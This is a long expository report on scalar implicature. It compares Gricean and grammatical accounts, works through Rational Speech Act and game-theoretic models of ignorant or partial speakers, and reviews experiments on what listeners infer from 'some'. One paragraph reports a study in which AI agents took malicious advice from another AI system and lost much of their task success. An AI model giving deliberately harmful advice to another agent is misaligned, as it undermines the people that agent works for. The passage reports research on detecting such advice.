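Suppose all forty tests have passed and the assistant says "some" to get his extra week. On Grice's account, he has said something true and implicated something false. On the grammatical account, if his sentence contained exh, he has said something false, and the game-show contestant's complaint, "What you said was wrong," would apply to him word for word. He could still claim he meant the sentence without exh, and because exh is silent, no recording could prove otherwise. But his defense would then be that his statement was ambiguous, not that he had merely hinted at something false.

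The two theories also differ on the effect of the manager's distrust. If Grice is right, doubting that the assistant would have said "all" removes her grounds for inferring "not all", but under the grammatical theory the strengthened reading remains available however little she trusts his motives. She can then decide that he meant the plain sentence, or that he meant the strengthened one and she doesn't believe it. Fox allows that listeners may find the plain reading more attractive when a speaker is free to hold things back, because they then have one less reason to prefer the strengthened reading.

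Listeners need not settle on the plain reading. The contestants know that the host is withholding almost everything, but if Fox is right they can still believe "not both", because they trust her not to say anything false. A manager who thinks her assistant is merely evasive could likewise go on believing "not all". Unless she settles on the plain reading, she can reject "not all" only by suspecting him of stating a falsehood, which is a more serious suspicion than evasiveness.

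## Probabilistic models of a speaker who may be ignorant or partial

In the five-line derivation, the manager either assumes that her assistant knows the results or she doesn't, and likewise for his goodwill. Usually she will be fairly confident of both but not certain of either. Probabilistic models can represent this partial confidence and calculate how much it should weaken her inference to "not all".

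The best-known probabilistic models of speakers are Rational Speech Act (RSA) models, in which a listener works out the facts by reasoning about how a speaker chooses words. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published the basic version in 2012. *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013) extended it to speakers who have seen only part of the facts.

### The equations

Suppose there are three apples. A speaker looks at one, two or all three of them and says, "Some of the apples are red." A listener who can't see the apples wants to know how many are red. He uses Bayes' rule:

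P(s | w, a) ∝ P(w | s, a) × P(s)

Here s is the state of the world, in this case the number of red apples, from 0 to 3. The speaker's words are w, and a is her access, the number of apples she has looked at. P(s) is the probability the listener gave each state before hearing the speaker. P(w | s, a) is the probability that a speaker with that access would choose those words if s were the true state. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener multiplies the two probabilities for each state, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

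To fill in P(w | s, a), he needs a theory of how she chooses her words. It starts from an imaginary literal listener, who rules out every state in which the words are false and spreads his belief evenly over the rest. The model writes this belief as P_lex(s | w), where "lex" is short for lexicon. The value of saying w when the true state is s is then

U(w, s) = ln P_lex(s | w)

This is the natural logarithm of the probability that the literal listener assigns to the true state. It is zero if the words identify the state exactly, negative if they leave other states open, and minus infinity if they are false.

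A speaker who hasn't looked at every apple may not know s. She has only an observation o, the number of red apples among those she looked at, so she averages the value of each utterance over the states she still thinks possible:

P(w | o, a) ∝ exp(α × E[U(w, s)])

E stands for this average, weighted by her own beliefs given what she saw, and exp is the exponential function. This way of choosing, called softmax, makes more informative utterances more likely but not certain, and α controls how strongly she prefers them. With a very large α, she almost always picks the most informative utterance. As α approaches zero, she picks at random among the utterances she knows to be true.

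Finally, the listener knows how many apples she looked at but not what she saw, so he adds up the possibilities:

P(w | s, a) = Σ P(w | o, a) × P(o | s, a), summed over every o

P(o | s, a) is the probability that the speaker sees o red apples when she looks at a of the three, if s of the three are red.

In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) rewrite the choice rule for a speaker who knows the state as a product of an utterance's truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner. Goodman and Stuhlmüller leave out economy. The parameter α affects only informativeness and economy, so a speaker can care very little about being informative and still never say anything false.

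### Three apples

Suppose the listener starts out thinking that 0, 1, 2 and 3 red apples are equally likely. The speaker can say "none", "some" or "all", and α is 1. "Some" is true if there are 1, 2 or 3 red apples, so a literal listener who hears it gives each of these a probability of 1/3.

Now suppose the speaker has looked at all three apples, so she knows the state and has nothing to average. With α at 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and she chooses each utterance in proportion to P_lex. If all three apples are red, "all" scores 1, "some" scores 1/3 and "none" scores 0. The scores add up to 4/3, so she says "all" three quarters of the time and "some" one quarter of the time. If one or two apples are red, only "some" is true, so she always says it. A listener who hears "some" therefore gives one, two and three red apples weights of 1, 1 and 1/4. The probability of three red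 apples is then 1/4 divided by 9/4, or 1/9.

If she has looked at only two apples and both are red, she thinks it three times as likely that all three are red as that only two are. But she can't say "all", because it would be false if the third apple were green, and one value of minus infinity makes the whole average minus infinity. So she says "some", as she does if only one of the two is red. (If neither is red, she can't be sure that any of the three statements is true, and the model has to let her stay silent. This makes no difference to what "some" conveys.) The chance that she sees at least one red apple, and so says "some", is 2/3 if one of the three apples is red and 1 if two or three are. Once she says "some", the probability that all three are red is therefore 1 divided by 8/3, or 3/8.

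If the speaker has seen only one of the three apples, she says "some" if that apple is red. The chance of this is 1/3 if one of the three is red, 2/3 if two are, and 1 if all three are. If the listener considered these three cases equally likely beforehand, the probability that all three apples are red is 1/2 after hearing "some".

| Apples the speaker has seen | Chance of "some" if one is red | If two are red | If three are red | Probability of three red after "some" |
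|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/9 |
| Two | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 3/8 |
| One | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two results are higher than the literal listener's 1/3. When a speaker who has seen only one apple says "some", the listener learns that this apple was red, which was more likely to happen if all the apples are red. The speaker's ignorance removes the implicature, so "some" is then weak evidence for "all".

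The 1/9 depends on α. When Goodman and Stuhlmüller fitted the model to people's bets in two experiments, an α of 3.4 fit best. In this example, that value would lower the probability from 1/9 to about 0.01. With α close to zero, the probability is about 1/5, which is still below the literal 1/3. This is because a speaker who picks true statements at random has two to choose from when all the apples are red, but only one when only some of them are.

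The model can also produce part of an implicature. Suppose the speaker has seen two of three apples and says, "One of the apples is red", where "one" literally means at least one. She could have said "two" if both had been red, so the listener considers three red apples less likely. Two red apples remain plausible because the apple she hasn't seen may be red. With equal priors and α at 1, the probabilities of one, two and three red apples are about 0.36, 0.43 and 0.21. The listener treats her as competent about some alternatives and not others, much as in Sauerland's example of peas and broccoli.

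The listener's prior beliefs also matter. Suppose he was 90 per cent sure that all three apples were red and divided the rest evenly among the other states. Taken literally, "some" would raise his confidence to 93 per cent. Hearing it from a helpful speaker who has seen all the apples lowers his confidence to 77 per cent. As Scontras and colleagues point out, an RSA listener can draw the inference "not all" and still think that "all" is probably true. Here he mostly concludes that the speaker chose her words loosely.

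Schwarz, in *RSA models of scalar implicature*, thinks it "terribly dodgy" to set the softmax parameter α by matching the model to behaviour, because this seems to presuppose that we can already measure how much people value an outcome. Multiplying all the speaker's values by ten has the same effect on her behaviour as multiplying α by ten. We therefore can't tell from a good fit whether a speaker chose her words carefully because she is careful by nature or because a lot was at stake. Goodman and Stuhlmüller take the list of alternatives as given, so RSA leaves open the old problem of explaining why the listener compares "some" with "all" and not with "several".

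### Adding doubt about motive

In Goodman and Stuhlmüller's model, the speaker may be ignorant but always tries to inform. The following extension lets the listener also doubt that the speaker is trying to inform. It is an illustration made for this report, not a published model.

Suppose again that the speaker has seen all three apples and the listener knows it. With probability c she is helpful and chooses her words as before, with α at 1. Otherwise she wants him to think that few apples are red, and she says "some" whenever it is true. If all three are red, the chance that she says "some" is

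c × 1/4 + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − 0.75c

If one or two are red, she says "some" in either case. The probability of three red apples after "some" is therefore

P(three | some) = (1 − 0.75c) / (3 − 0.75c)

The listener's probability that all the apples are red is 0.11 when he fully trusts the speaker (c = 1), 0.24 when c is 0.5, and 0.33 when c is 0. With complete distrust he returns to the literal reading, because he assumes that she says "some" whenever it is true, and so he learns only that it is true. His probability would exceed 1/3 only if he thought she was more likely to say "some" when all the apples are red than when one or two are.

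He can also revise his trust. Suppose he starts with c at 0.5. A helpful speaker says "some" with chances 1, 1 and 1/4 in the three states where it is true, which add up to 2.25. A partial speaker says it with chance 1 in each, which adds up to 3. After hearing "some", he should therefore lower the probability that she is helpful to 2.25/5.25, or 0.43. If he then learns that all three apples were red, he compares 1/4 with 1, and his trust drops to 0.20. If he learns that two were red, it returns to 0.5, because both kinds of speaker would have said "some". He therefore learns very little about her motives from the word alone, and much more from finding out what she left unsaid.

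All this assumes that he knows which way she leans. If she wants him to think that many apples are red, she will say "all" whenever it is true, and the probability of three red apples becomes c / (8 + c). This is still 0.11 for a fully trusted speaker (c = 1), but it now falls to 0.06 when c is 0.5 and to zero when c is 0. Distrust here makes the listener more certain of "not all", as it did for the manager whose assistant badly wanted to ship. A listener who is sure the speaker is partial but thinks each direction equally likely gives three red apples a probability of 0.20.

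### When the listener knows what the speaker wants

Models of conflicting interests often come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* (Franke, de Jager and van Rooij 2009, published in a journal in 2012) models speaker and listener as players with separate payoffs. The two are cooperating in Grice's sense if their payoffs are identical, and the game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

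No information can pass between players in a zero-sum game. In their example, Alice sees how a coin has landed and tells Bob "heads" or "tails", truthfully or not. Bob wins if he guesses correctly, and Alice wins if he doesn't, so he should ignore whatever she says. They then add a third possibility, in which a judge announces "share time" to Alice and both players win if Bob guesses it. Bob should believe Alice when she says "share time", but still ignore "heads" and "tails". A single number like c can't represent his trust, because it depends on what she tells him as well as on who she is.

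Another example keeps the speaker truthful. Michael and Tikitu have eaten all the cookies that Robert baked. Michael claims to be on a diet, but he has crumbs all over his face and admits to having eaten "some" of them. He wants Robert to believe that he didn't eat them all, whether or not he did:

| | Robert believes "some but not all" | Robert believes "all" |
|---|---|---|
| Michael ate some but not all | Michael 1, Robert 1 | Michael 0, Robert 0 |
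| Michael ate them all | Michael 1, Robert 0 | Michael 0, Robert 1 |

If both men know these payoffs, Robert shouldn't infer "not all", because Michael would never have said "all", even if it were true. This is the case where c is 0 in the apple illustration.

A conflict of interest doesn't always remove the implicature. At an interview with a Portuguese company, a candidate whose family would move with him is asked whether he speaks Portuguese, and he answers, "My wife does." The interviewers will conclude that he doesn't, although he would much prefer that they didn't, because it would certainly have been in his interest to say so if he did. Economists study such inferences in disclosure games, where a seller can keep quiet but not lie. The interviewers conclude nothing about whether his children speak Portuguese, because that would not help him get the job.

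The listener may also have to work out the speaker's motive and the facts together. In Grice's French example, the friend who answers "somewhere in the South of France" might know the town and prefer to keep it secret. Franke, de Jager and van Rooij model this by doubling the states, so that each town appears once with a willing speaker and once with an unwilling one. In the only reasonable equilibrium, the speaker names the town if she is willing and otherwise gives the vague answer. The listener then concludes from a vague answer that she doesn't want to tell him. But this model leaves out speakers who don't know the town. If the listener thinks the speaker may be one of them, an unwilling speaker can give the vague answer without revealing that she is unwilling.

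The cookie game again raises the question of why Michael would try to mislead Robert, who knows what Michael wants. In *Strategies of Deception*, Franke and colleagues describe a solution from the 2012 version of *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* that assumes people reason only to a limited depth. A level-0 speaker tells the truth without considering the listener, and a level-0 listener believes every statement without considering the speaker's aims. At each higher level, a player gives the best response to a player one level below.

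In the cookie example, a level-0 Robert who hears "some" rules out only "none" and has to guess. A level-1 Michael expects this, so he says "some" even if he ate them all, since "all" would certainly give him away and Robert's guess might not. A level-2 Robert expects Michael to do this and learns nothing from "some". Michael can attempt the deception without either player being irrational, as long as he thinks Robert reasons less deeply than he does. Franke and colleagues cite a good deal of evidence that people take only a few steps of this reasoning.

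Robert doesn't actually believe "not all" at any of these levels. At level 0 he may guess it, and at level 2 he knows not to infer it. To believe it, he has to reason about why Michael didn't say "all" while assuming that Michael wants to inform him. In their 2009 draft, Franke, de Jager and van Rooij place such a listener between a naive one, who takes "some" at face value, and a more sophisticated one, who works out the implicature and then sees through it. The naive and sophisticated listeners end up with much the same belief, although only the sophisticated one has learned anything about Michael. Limited depth of reasoning explains why Michael tries to mislead Robert, but for the attempt to succeed fully, Robert must also be wrong about what Michael wants.

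### Weak evidence that backfires

When a speaker has a known interest, a weak argument in her favour can make listeners believe her less. If a prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may come to think the defendant more likely to be innocent than before. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, explain it by adding a second goal to the RSA speaker:

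U = ln P_lex(s | w) + β × ln P_lex(s\* | w)

The first term is the familiar value of conveying the true state s. The second is the value of convincing the listener of s\*, the state the speaker wants him to believe in, and β measures how much she cares about it. When β is zero, she is an ordinary RSA speaker. When β is large and s\* is true, she will choose the strongest evidence she has. If she offers weak evidence, the listener can therefore infer that she had nothing stronger, just as he infers from "some" that she couldn't say "all".

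To test this, Barnett and colleagues devised a game called the Stick Contest. Five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, are hidden from a judge, who has to decide whether their average length is more or less than five inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks. The judge knows that one contestant earns a reward if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter". Each contestant may reveal exactly one stick, so neither can lie.

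Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" reveals a six-inch stick. The average of all five sticks exceeds five inches only if the other four average more than 4.75. If she picked the stick at random, the others should average about five, so the judge should lean slightly towards "longer". If she picked her longest stick, none of the others is longer than six inches. Assuming all lengths are equally common, those four will probably average around three and a half inches, so the judge should lean heavily towards "shorter".

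The 723 participants first imagined themselves as contestants holding sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and said which one each contestant would show. Then they acted as the judge, saw a stick and answered by moving a slider. About two thirds had expected the contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw the weakest favourable stick, their average answer was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, so the evidence had backfired. The others, who had expected weaker sticks, averaged 50.1.

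The model predicts this result, while theories that ignore the speaker don't predict any link between the two tasks. However, Barnett and colleagues did not assign people to expect strong or weak evidence, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they were thinking. They used attention checks and asked people to explain their answers, which makes carelessness less likely. Of the models they compared, a version of RSA that took people's expectations into account fitted the data best, but not by much. It scored −16.4 on a measure where lower is better, against −13.3 for the best rival that ignored the speaker, and both scores had standard errors of more than nine.

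The participants saw sticks, not sentences, so the experiment tests inferences from what a speaker leaves out and bears only indirectly on "some". Barnett and colleagues mention a similar inference from words in work by Harris, Corner and Hahn on faint praise, such as saying only that "James has very good handwriting." The listener infers that the speaker has nothing better to say about James, but only if the listener thinks the speaker would know of James's other merits, so faint praise from someone who has barely met James doesn't count against him.

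### Where the trust comes from

The models predict what a listener should conclude given his view of the speaker, but they mostly take that view as given. Goodman and Stuhlmüller assume that the speaker and listener both know how many apples the speaker has looked at. In the cookie game, Robert knows Michael's payoffs. Barnett and colleagues told participants what each contestant wanted and, before they judged any sticks, asked them to think about what a contestant would show. They explicitly don't claim that people reason this way spontaneously.

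They also show how to drop the assumption of a known bias. The listener can start with a range of possible values for β and average over them. The speaker can then try to look neutral by avoiding her strongest evidence, and some participants who expected weaker sticks may have had this in mind. But the model doesn't supply the starting probability that the listener needs for each value of β.

Message Exchange games face the same difficulty. In these games, an imagined jury scores each side in a dispute partly on its credibility. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) note in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* that nobody can observe this credibility directly in most real conversations. As a substitute, their study of courtroom cross-examinations had people annotate the testimony for features based on Grice's maxims.

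A listener could instead estimate the speaker's goodwill from what she says. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, propose a way for AI agents to do this when another AI system advises them. The agent judges how much the suggested action would help with its task, updates its estimate of the adviser's goals, and weighs that estimate against its ability to do the task alone.

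That approach requires a listener who can assess the advice independently. The agents could, since the estimates they gave when asked reliably separated good suggestions from bad ones. Yet without the proposed method, malicious advice still lowered their success rate by about 41 percentage points on average, so they were not fully using this ability. The manager is in a worse position because she asked her assistant about the tests without having read the log, and unless she reads it she has nothing to check "some" against.

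The results therefore depend mostly on the starting value of c. Suppose the listener in the apple illustration begins 95 per cent sure that the speaker is helpful. After hearing "some", he gives "all three" a probability of 0.13, barely more than the 0.11 given by a listener with no doubts. Even if he then discovers that all three apples were red, his trust falls only to 0.83, because with α at 1 he thinks that helpful speakers say "some" in that situation a quarter of the time. With α at 3.4, he would expect them to say it about one time in forty, and his trust would fall to 0.31 after the same discovery.

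## Experiments on speakers who have seen only part of the facts

If Goodman and Stuhlmüller's model is right, people should infer "not all" when the speaker has seen everything, but mostly not when she has seen only part. They tested this by having people bet on what a speaker's words meant. Other researchers have used reading times, eye movements and brain activity to find out how soon a speaker's knowledge affects what listeners take her to mean.

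### Laura's letters

Goodman and Stuhlmüller recruited 50 people online for each of two experiments. In one of their six stories, letters to Laura's company almost always have checks inside, and she has received three letters today. Participants first divided $100 among the possible numbers of letters with checks, from zero to three, betting more on the numbers they thought more likely. Laura then told them on the phone that she had looked at two of the three letters, and added, "Some of the letters have checks inside." Participants bet again on the number of letters with checks, and then on whether Laura knew exactly how many there were.

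Each participant read three stories. In one the speaker had looked at a single object, in another at two, and in another at all three. The stories made the property very common so that researchers could tell the implicature apart from people's prior expectations. In Laura's story, for example, if people had thought checks were rare, they would have bet against three checks whatever she said.

When Laura had opened all three letters, people bet far more on two checks than on three. When she had opened only one or two, they did not bet reliably more on two than on three. This result is weak evidence by itself, since there were only about thirty bets in each case. But people clearly bet more on three checks when Laura had opened one or two letters than when she had opened all three.

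In the second experiment, Laura gave a number instead of saying "some". If she had opened all three letters and said that one had checks inside, people bet mostly on exactly one. If she had opened one letter and found a check, they bet more on three than on one. If she had opened two letters and said that one had checks inside, they bet more on one than on three, but no more on one than on two, which is the partial inference that the model predicts. Goodman and Stuhlmüller argue that a self-contained language module, working without general knowledge about the speaker, would be unlikely to produce this fine-grained pattern.

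The number results have a simpler explanation. People may have taken Laura to mean exactly one of the letters she had opened, and left the unopened letter to chance. They would then be using what she had seen only to work out which letters she was talking about. This fits "some" less well. If people had taken Laura to mean some but not all of the two letters she had opened, they would have bet against three checks, and they didn't reliably do so.

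A more serious problem is that many participants did not accept that Laura was only partly informed. On average, they bet $27 that she knew the exact number when she had opened one letter, $35 when she had opened two, and $93 when she had opened all three. In the number experiment, they bet an average of $42 that a partly informed speaker had complete knowledge. Goodman and Stuhlmüller suggest that participants may have thought the speaker could have learned the answer in some other way.

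For their main tests they left out every trial in which a participant had put less than $70 on the expected answer about Laura's knowledge. Their statistics for "some" imply that 44 of the 50 trials with full access remained, but only 32 of the 50 in which she had opened one letter and 29 of the 50 in which she had opened two. The exclusions make sense if participants judged what Laura knew before interpreting her words. But participants answered the question about her knowledge last. Someone who had already concluded that exactly two letters contained checks might have decided that Laura must know, to make sense of their own answer. In that case the exclusions removed the people who drew the implicature despite her limited access.

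Goodman and Stuhlmüller partly answer this worry by fitting an extended model to all the trials, using each participant's own bet about what Laura knew. The model's predictions correlated at .95 with the average bets and at .75 with the typical participant's bets. People's conclusions about the checks therefore varied with their views of Laura's knowledge, although we can't tell from this which came first.

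When people bet on what Laura knew, they thought there was a fair chance that she knew the total, even though she had just said how many letters she had looked at. A listener who has heard nothing about what the speaker has seen may well be more willing to assume that the speaker knows.

### Early or late

If listeners consider the speaker's knowledge from the start, they need never infer "not all" when a speaker who has seen only part of the facts says "some". If they consider it only afterwards, they may first infer "not all" and then have to reject that inference, which a distracted listener might fail to do.

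Bergen and Grodner (2012), in *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences*, measured how long people spent on each part of a text they read at their own pace. In some passages the speaker should have known whether "all" was true, and in others he merely might have known. Katsos, Gonzales de Linares and colleagues (2023), in *Perspective-taking in deriving implicatures*, give an example. The speaker says either that he meticulously compiled an investment report or that he skimmed it, then adds, "Some of the real-estate investments lost money." The next sentence begins with "The rest". A reader who has inferred "not all" is already thinking of some investments that didn't lose money, so he should easily see what "the rest" refers to.

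Bergen and Grodner found that when the speaker had compiled the report, readers spent longer on "some of the" and less time on "the rest". When he had only skimmed it, the pattern reversed. The slower reading of "some of the" suggests that readers were already taking his knowledge into account when they reached that phrase. His knowledge made no difference when the text conveyed the same meanings literally, so the sentence about compiling or skimming the report could not by itself have caused the effect. One could still object that someone who compiles a report meticulously probably also chooses his words more carefully than someone who skims it.

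Breheny, Ferguson and Katsos (2013), in *Taking the Epistemic Step*, tracked people's eyes as they watched events on a screen and listened to a speaker describe them. A woman puts a spoon into each of two boxes, then adds a fork to one of them. If the speaker has seen all of this and mentions only a spoon, the speaker must mean the box without the fork, so listeners can look towards it before the sentence ends. In some trials, a barrier hid the fork from the speaker but not from the participant, so the speaker's words could apply to either box. According to Katsos and colleagues, participants looked at either box in these trials, while Spychalska, Reimer and colleagues (2021), in *The Cost of the Epistemic Step*, describe them as slower to anticipate the right one. On both accounts, the speaker's knowledge affected where people looked while they were still listening.

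Spychalska and colleagues' own experiments suggest that its effect comes later. They recorded brain activity while German speakers looked at four open cards on a table and two face-down cards beside it. All four open cards might show apples, for example, and two or three of them also hedgehogs. A previous player called Lena, who hadn't seen the face-down cards either, then said one of two things:

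- "Some cards on the table contain apples." Lena can see all the cards she is talking about, and all of them contain apples.
- "Some cards in the game contain apples." She can see only four of the six.

Participants judged whether each statement was appropriate. Of the 44 people whose judgments Spychalska and colleagues analysed in the first experiment, 33 accepted both statements and so read "some" literally throughout. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they described a statement as inappropriate if it was false or if nobody could tell whether it was true, and did not mention statements that gave too little information. Ten people rejected the statement about the table but accepted the one about the game, so they drew the implicature only when Lena could see everything. One person rejected both.

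The researchers had usable brain recordings for nine of these ten. When Lena was talking about the whole game, their brains responded differently to "apples", which appeared on every open card, than to "hedgehogs", which did not. The difference emerged about 650 milliseconds after the word began, later than the N400, a brain response that reflects how unexpected a word is and peaks at around 400 milliseconds. Spychalska and colleagues attribute the late response to evaluating whether Lena was in a position to know.

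Nine people is a very small group, so the researchers ran a second experiment with participants they had screened for a tendency to draw the implicature. Among the 15 who suspended it when Lena couldn't see everything, the same comparison narrowly missed significance (p = 0.069). But when they heard that some cards contained apples, their brains responded differently depending on whether Lena was talking about the game or the table, and this difference appeared only after about 600 milliseconds. The timing was similar in the first experiment, but the evidence for the effect is modest.

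A conference abstract, *Implicatures in Epistemically Uncertain Contexts* (2026), describes another experiment, in virtual reality, in which the listener could see everything and the speaker could see only part. People's answers depended on what the speaker could see, but their early brain responses did not. When the listener knew that an "all" sentence was true, the N400 was smaller than for a false sentence, whether or not the speaker could have known it was true. "Some" sentences produced no significant brain effects. The abstract concludes that listeners derive weak inferences at a relatively late stage. It reports no sample sizes, so it's hard to judge how much weight to give the absence of an early effect.

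The studies may disagree less than they seem to. Before reaching "some", Bergen and Grodner's readers had learned how well the speaker knew the report. Lena's listeners had to hear "some cards" and then "in the game" before they could work out that she hadn't seen all the cards in question, and the critical noun followed almost at once. A manager is more like Bergen and Grodner's readers if she knows, before her assistant speaks, that the test run is only half finished. If she instead has to work out from his answer which tests he means, and then remember whether he has seen them, she may take longer to realise that "not all" doesn't follow.

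Brain imaging has not settled whether people think about the speaker's mind in these cases. The same abstract cites a 2021 study by Feng and colleagues, in which implicatures that depend on a particular context activated brain regions associated with reasoning about other minds, but scalar ones did not. It also cites a 2025 study by Kampa and colleagues that did find such activity during scalar inferences.

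### When the listener knows more than the speaker

Participants could have passed Spychalska and colleagues' task without considering what Lena knew. They couldn't see the face-down cards either, so they would have suspended the implicature on the same trials if they had relied only on their own knowledge. To find out whose knowledge matters, experimenters have to let the listener see something the speaker can't.

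Katsos and colleagues used a display of four cards, one of which the speaker couldn't see. The speaker asked for "the card with pears". In the critical trials, she could see a card with pears and bananas, but only the participant could see the card with just pears. She must have meant the card with pears and bananas, since it was the only card with pears that she knew about. But if participants treated the speaker as knowing what they knew, they would infer "pears and nothing else" and pick the hidden card.

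They ran the experiment first with written instructions and 59 participants, then with spoken instructions and 49. In the second version they explicitly told participants that the speaker couldn't ask for a card she couldn't see.

| Cards with pears in the display | Correct, written | Correct, spoken |
|---|---|---|
| One, visible to both | 98% | 98% |
| Pears only and pears with another fruit, both visible to both | 96% | 93% |
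| Two identical cards, one hidden from the speaker | 90% | 93% |
| Pears with bananas visible to both; pears only hidden from the speaker | 78% | 75% |
| Pears with another fruit and pears only, both visible to both; a second pears-only card hidden from the speaker | 93% | 92% |

In nearly all the errors on critical trials, participants chose the hidden card (63 of 67 errors with written instructions and 92 of 100 with spoken ones). They knew which card was hidden, because they made only 3 mistakes in 392 trials when the experimenters asked them to pick the card that the speaker couldn't see. In a separate test, 25 people rated descriptions like "the card with pears" for a card that also showed bananas. As long as the description picked out only one card, 98 per cent of the ratings were "good" or "kind of good", so participants did not avoid the right card because the description seemed bad.

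Most people usually took the speaker's view into account. But in roughly a fifth of the critical trials, or slightly more, they drew an inference that made sense only if the speaker knew what the participants knew. This is a problem for Grice's account as a description of how people think, because on that account listeners shouldn't draw the implicature without considering what the speaker knows.

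Katsos and colleagues suggest that people have several strategies for interpreting what they hear. The cheapest is to assume that the speaker knows what they know, which is usually true of people who are looking at the same things. They switch when something signals that this won't do. In the eye-tracking experiment of Breheny and colleagues, the barrier blocked the speaker's view only on some trials, which may have been such a signal. In the card task, every display had a hidden card, so it didn't mark out any trial as special. (Breheny and colleagues also reported their results as group averages, which could conceal a few participants who relied on their own view.)

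The last row of the table suggests another kind of signal. There, a participant who ignores the speaker's view is left with two cards that show only pears and can't choose between them. Katsos and colleagues think this may make people realise that they have missed something. In the critical trials, a single card seemed to fit, so participants had no reason to think again. Katsos and colleagues also consider the possibility that people weigh both views at once. The speaker's view would then only have to settle a choice between two equally good cards in the last row, but would have to outweigh the listener's own view in the critical trials.

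Earlier work on how people identify objects fits both explanations. In a 2000 experiment by Keysar and others, described by Katsos and colleagues, listeners told to pick up the small candle often looked at an even smaller one that only they could see. When Hanna and others later used two identical red triangles, one of them hidden from the speaker, listeners favoured the one that both they and the speaker could see.

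What listeners themselves know may also help to explain a result by Dieuleveut and colleagues. Their participants could see a whole set of cards, while one of two players could see only part of it. Spychalska and colleagues report that when all the cards were hearts, up to 45 per cent of responses were that this player "cannot say" that some of the cards were hearts. Defenders of the grammatical account can explain this by the strengthened reading of "some". Spychalska and colleagues suggest that participants may have worried about misleading the other player, who might think that the speaker had seen every card. But participants also knew that all the cards were hearts, and some may have judged the sentence by what they knew.

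People don't seem to need an explicit count like Laura's to consider what a speaker knows, since Bergen and Grodner obtained their effect with a remark about how the speaker had treated a report. But the card experiment shows that people can know exactly what a speaker has missed and still fail to use it. Participants had no reason to doubt an answer that already seemed to work. The same could happen to a manager who takes "some of the tests passed" to mean that the release must wait. She can act on that answer, and nothing about it prompts her to wonder how much of the log her assistant has read.

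This comparison is limited because the card task tested ad hoc implicatures rather than "some", and its participants knew more than the speaker. The manager knows less than her assistant, so her mistake would be to assume he knows something about the results that neither of them knows, rather than to assume he knows what she does.

### With and without a partner

Many of these experiments require participants to think about the speaker. Porrini and colleagues point this out about earlier research, which generally compared two kinds of speaker. Such a comparison can't show whether people think about the speaker as part of drawing an implicature or only because the task requires it. Porrini and colleagues therefore compared participants who had a partner with participants who had none, using the card game described earlier. In that game, choosing a covered card over a visible one meant that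 the participant had drawn the implicature.

In the first experiment, 95 of the 195 participants in the analysis believed that other players had written the descriptions. According to the instructions, these players had seen both cards, knew which one would win and wanted the participant to pick it. To make the players seem real, the researchers gave them initials and showed the three dots that usually mean someone is typing.

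Having a partner roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose the covered card, so someone who would otherwise choose it half the time would choose it about two thirds of the time. Porrini and colleagues' coefficients give a factor of about 2.0 when the preceding rounds had used the same kind of scale as the critical one, and 2.3 when they had used a different kind. In a second experiment, with 110 participants, the factor was about 2.2. Preceding rounds on the same kind of scale had a larger effect than the partner. For example, participants who had to read a description as "some but not all" in those rounds were much more likely to read the next one that way.

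Participants may have paid more attention simply because they thought someone else was present, which can change how people perform even in tasks that don't involve communication. Porrini and colleagues reply that another person's presence alone should have affected all scales equally, whereas in the first experiment the partner had a larger effect on "some" than on ad hoc scales. But this difference disappeared in the second experiment, after they changed the covered cards to show how many symbols each one had. They take this as support for the idea that speakers matter for both kinds of scale, but it also removes much of their argument against the simpler explanation that participants just paid more attention.

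Even if thinking about the partner did cause the increase, we can't tell whether the partner's knowledge or helpfulness mattered, because every partner had both. Separating them would also require partners who wanted to help but had seen only one card, and partners who had seen both cards but didn't care whether the participant won.

The participants also didn't have to find out what their partners knew, because the instructions told them. Laura announces how many letters she has opened, and Lena's listeners know that she hasn't seen the face-down cards. These experiments show that people can use such information when they have it, but none let participants ask for it. An experiment closer to the manager's situation would leave out how many letters Laura had opened and let participants ask her one question before they bet. The researchers could then count how many asked whether she had opened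 them all.

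## Experiments on speakers who want the listener to lose

Dulcinati and Pouscoulous used a card game similar to Porrini and colleagues' but varied what the partner wanted. The partner always knew which card would win, so participants had reason to doubt only the partner's motives. They tested whether participants would stop deriving implicatures from a rival's statements, in line with the prediction drawn from Grice, or still derive them without necessarily believing them, as the vigilance account predicts.

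### A rival who can't lie

The 140 participants played online with a simulated partner. In each round they saw two cards, read the partner's short description of the winning card, and tried to click on that card. The partner wanted to help one group and wanted a second group to click on the losing card. The third group's partner also wanted them to lose, but the rules of their game forbade the partner to lie.

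The description fitted only one card in 16 of the 32 rounds and both cards in the other 16. For example, "On the winning card most of the objects are lamps" is true of a card with mostly lamps and of a card with only lamps, but the implicature "not all" fits only the first card. Clicking on the first card counted as an implicature-based choice.

Participants made fewer implicature-based choices against either rival than with a helpful partner. When the rival was free to lie, their choices did not differ reliably from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the rival had to tell the truth, they still chose the card that fitted the implicature more than half the time.

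We can learn little about implicature from the result for the rival who was free to lie. Such a rival could say "most of the objects are lamps" about a card with no lamps on it, so a suspicious participant would learn nothing even from the sentence's literal meaning. In a comprehension experiment from Dulcinati's thesis (2018), which Franke and colleagues summarise, participants treated both the plain assertions and the implicatures of an uncooperative speaker as false about half the time.

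The truthful rival is a much better test of truthful misleading. Participants could be certain that the description was true, but it was true of both cards, so they could tell the cards apart only by the implicature. The rival stood to gain if the implicature was false. The manager is in much the same position if her assistant would never say anything false to her but wants another week before the release. She can rely on "some of the tests passed", but she has no guarantee that the implicature "not all" is true.

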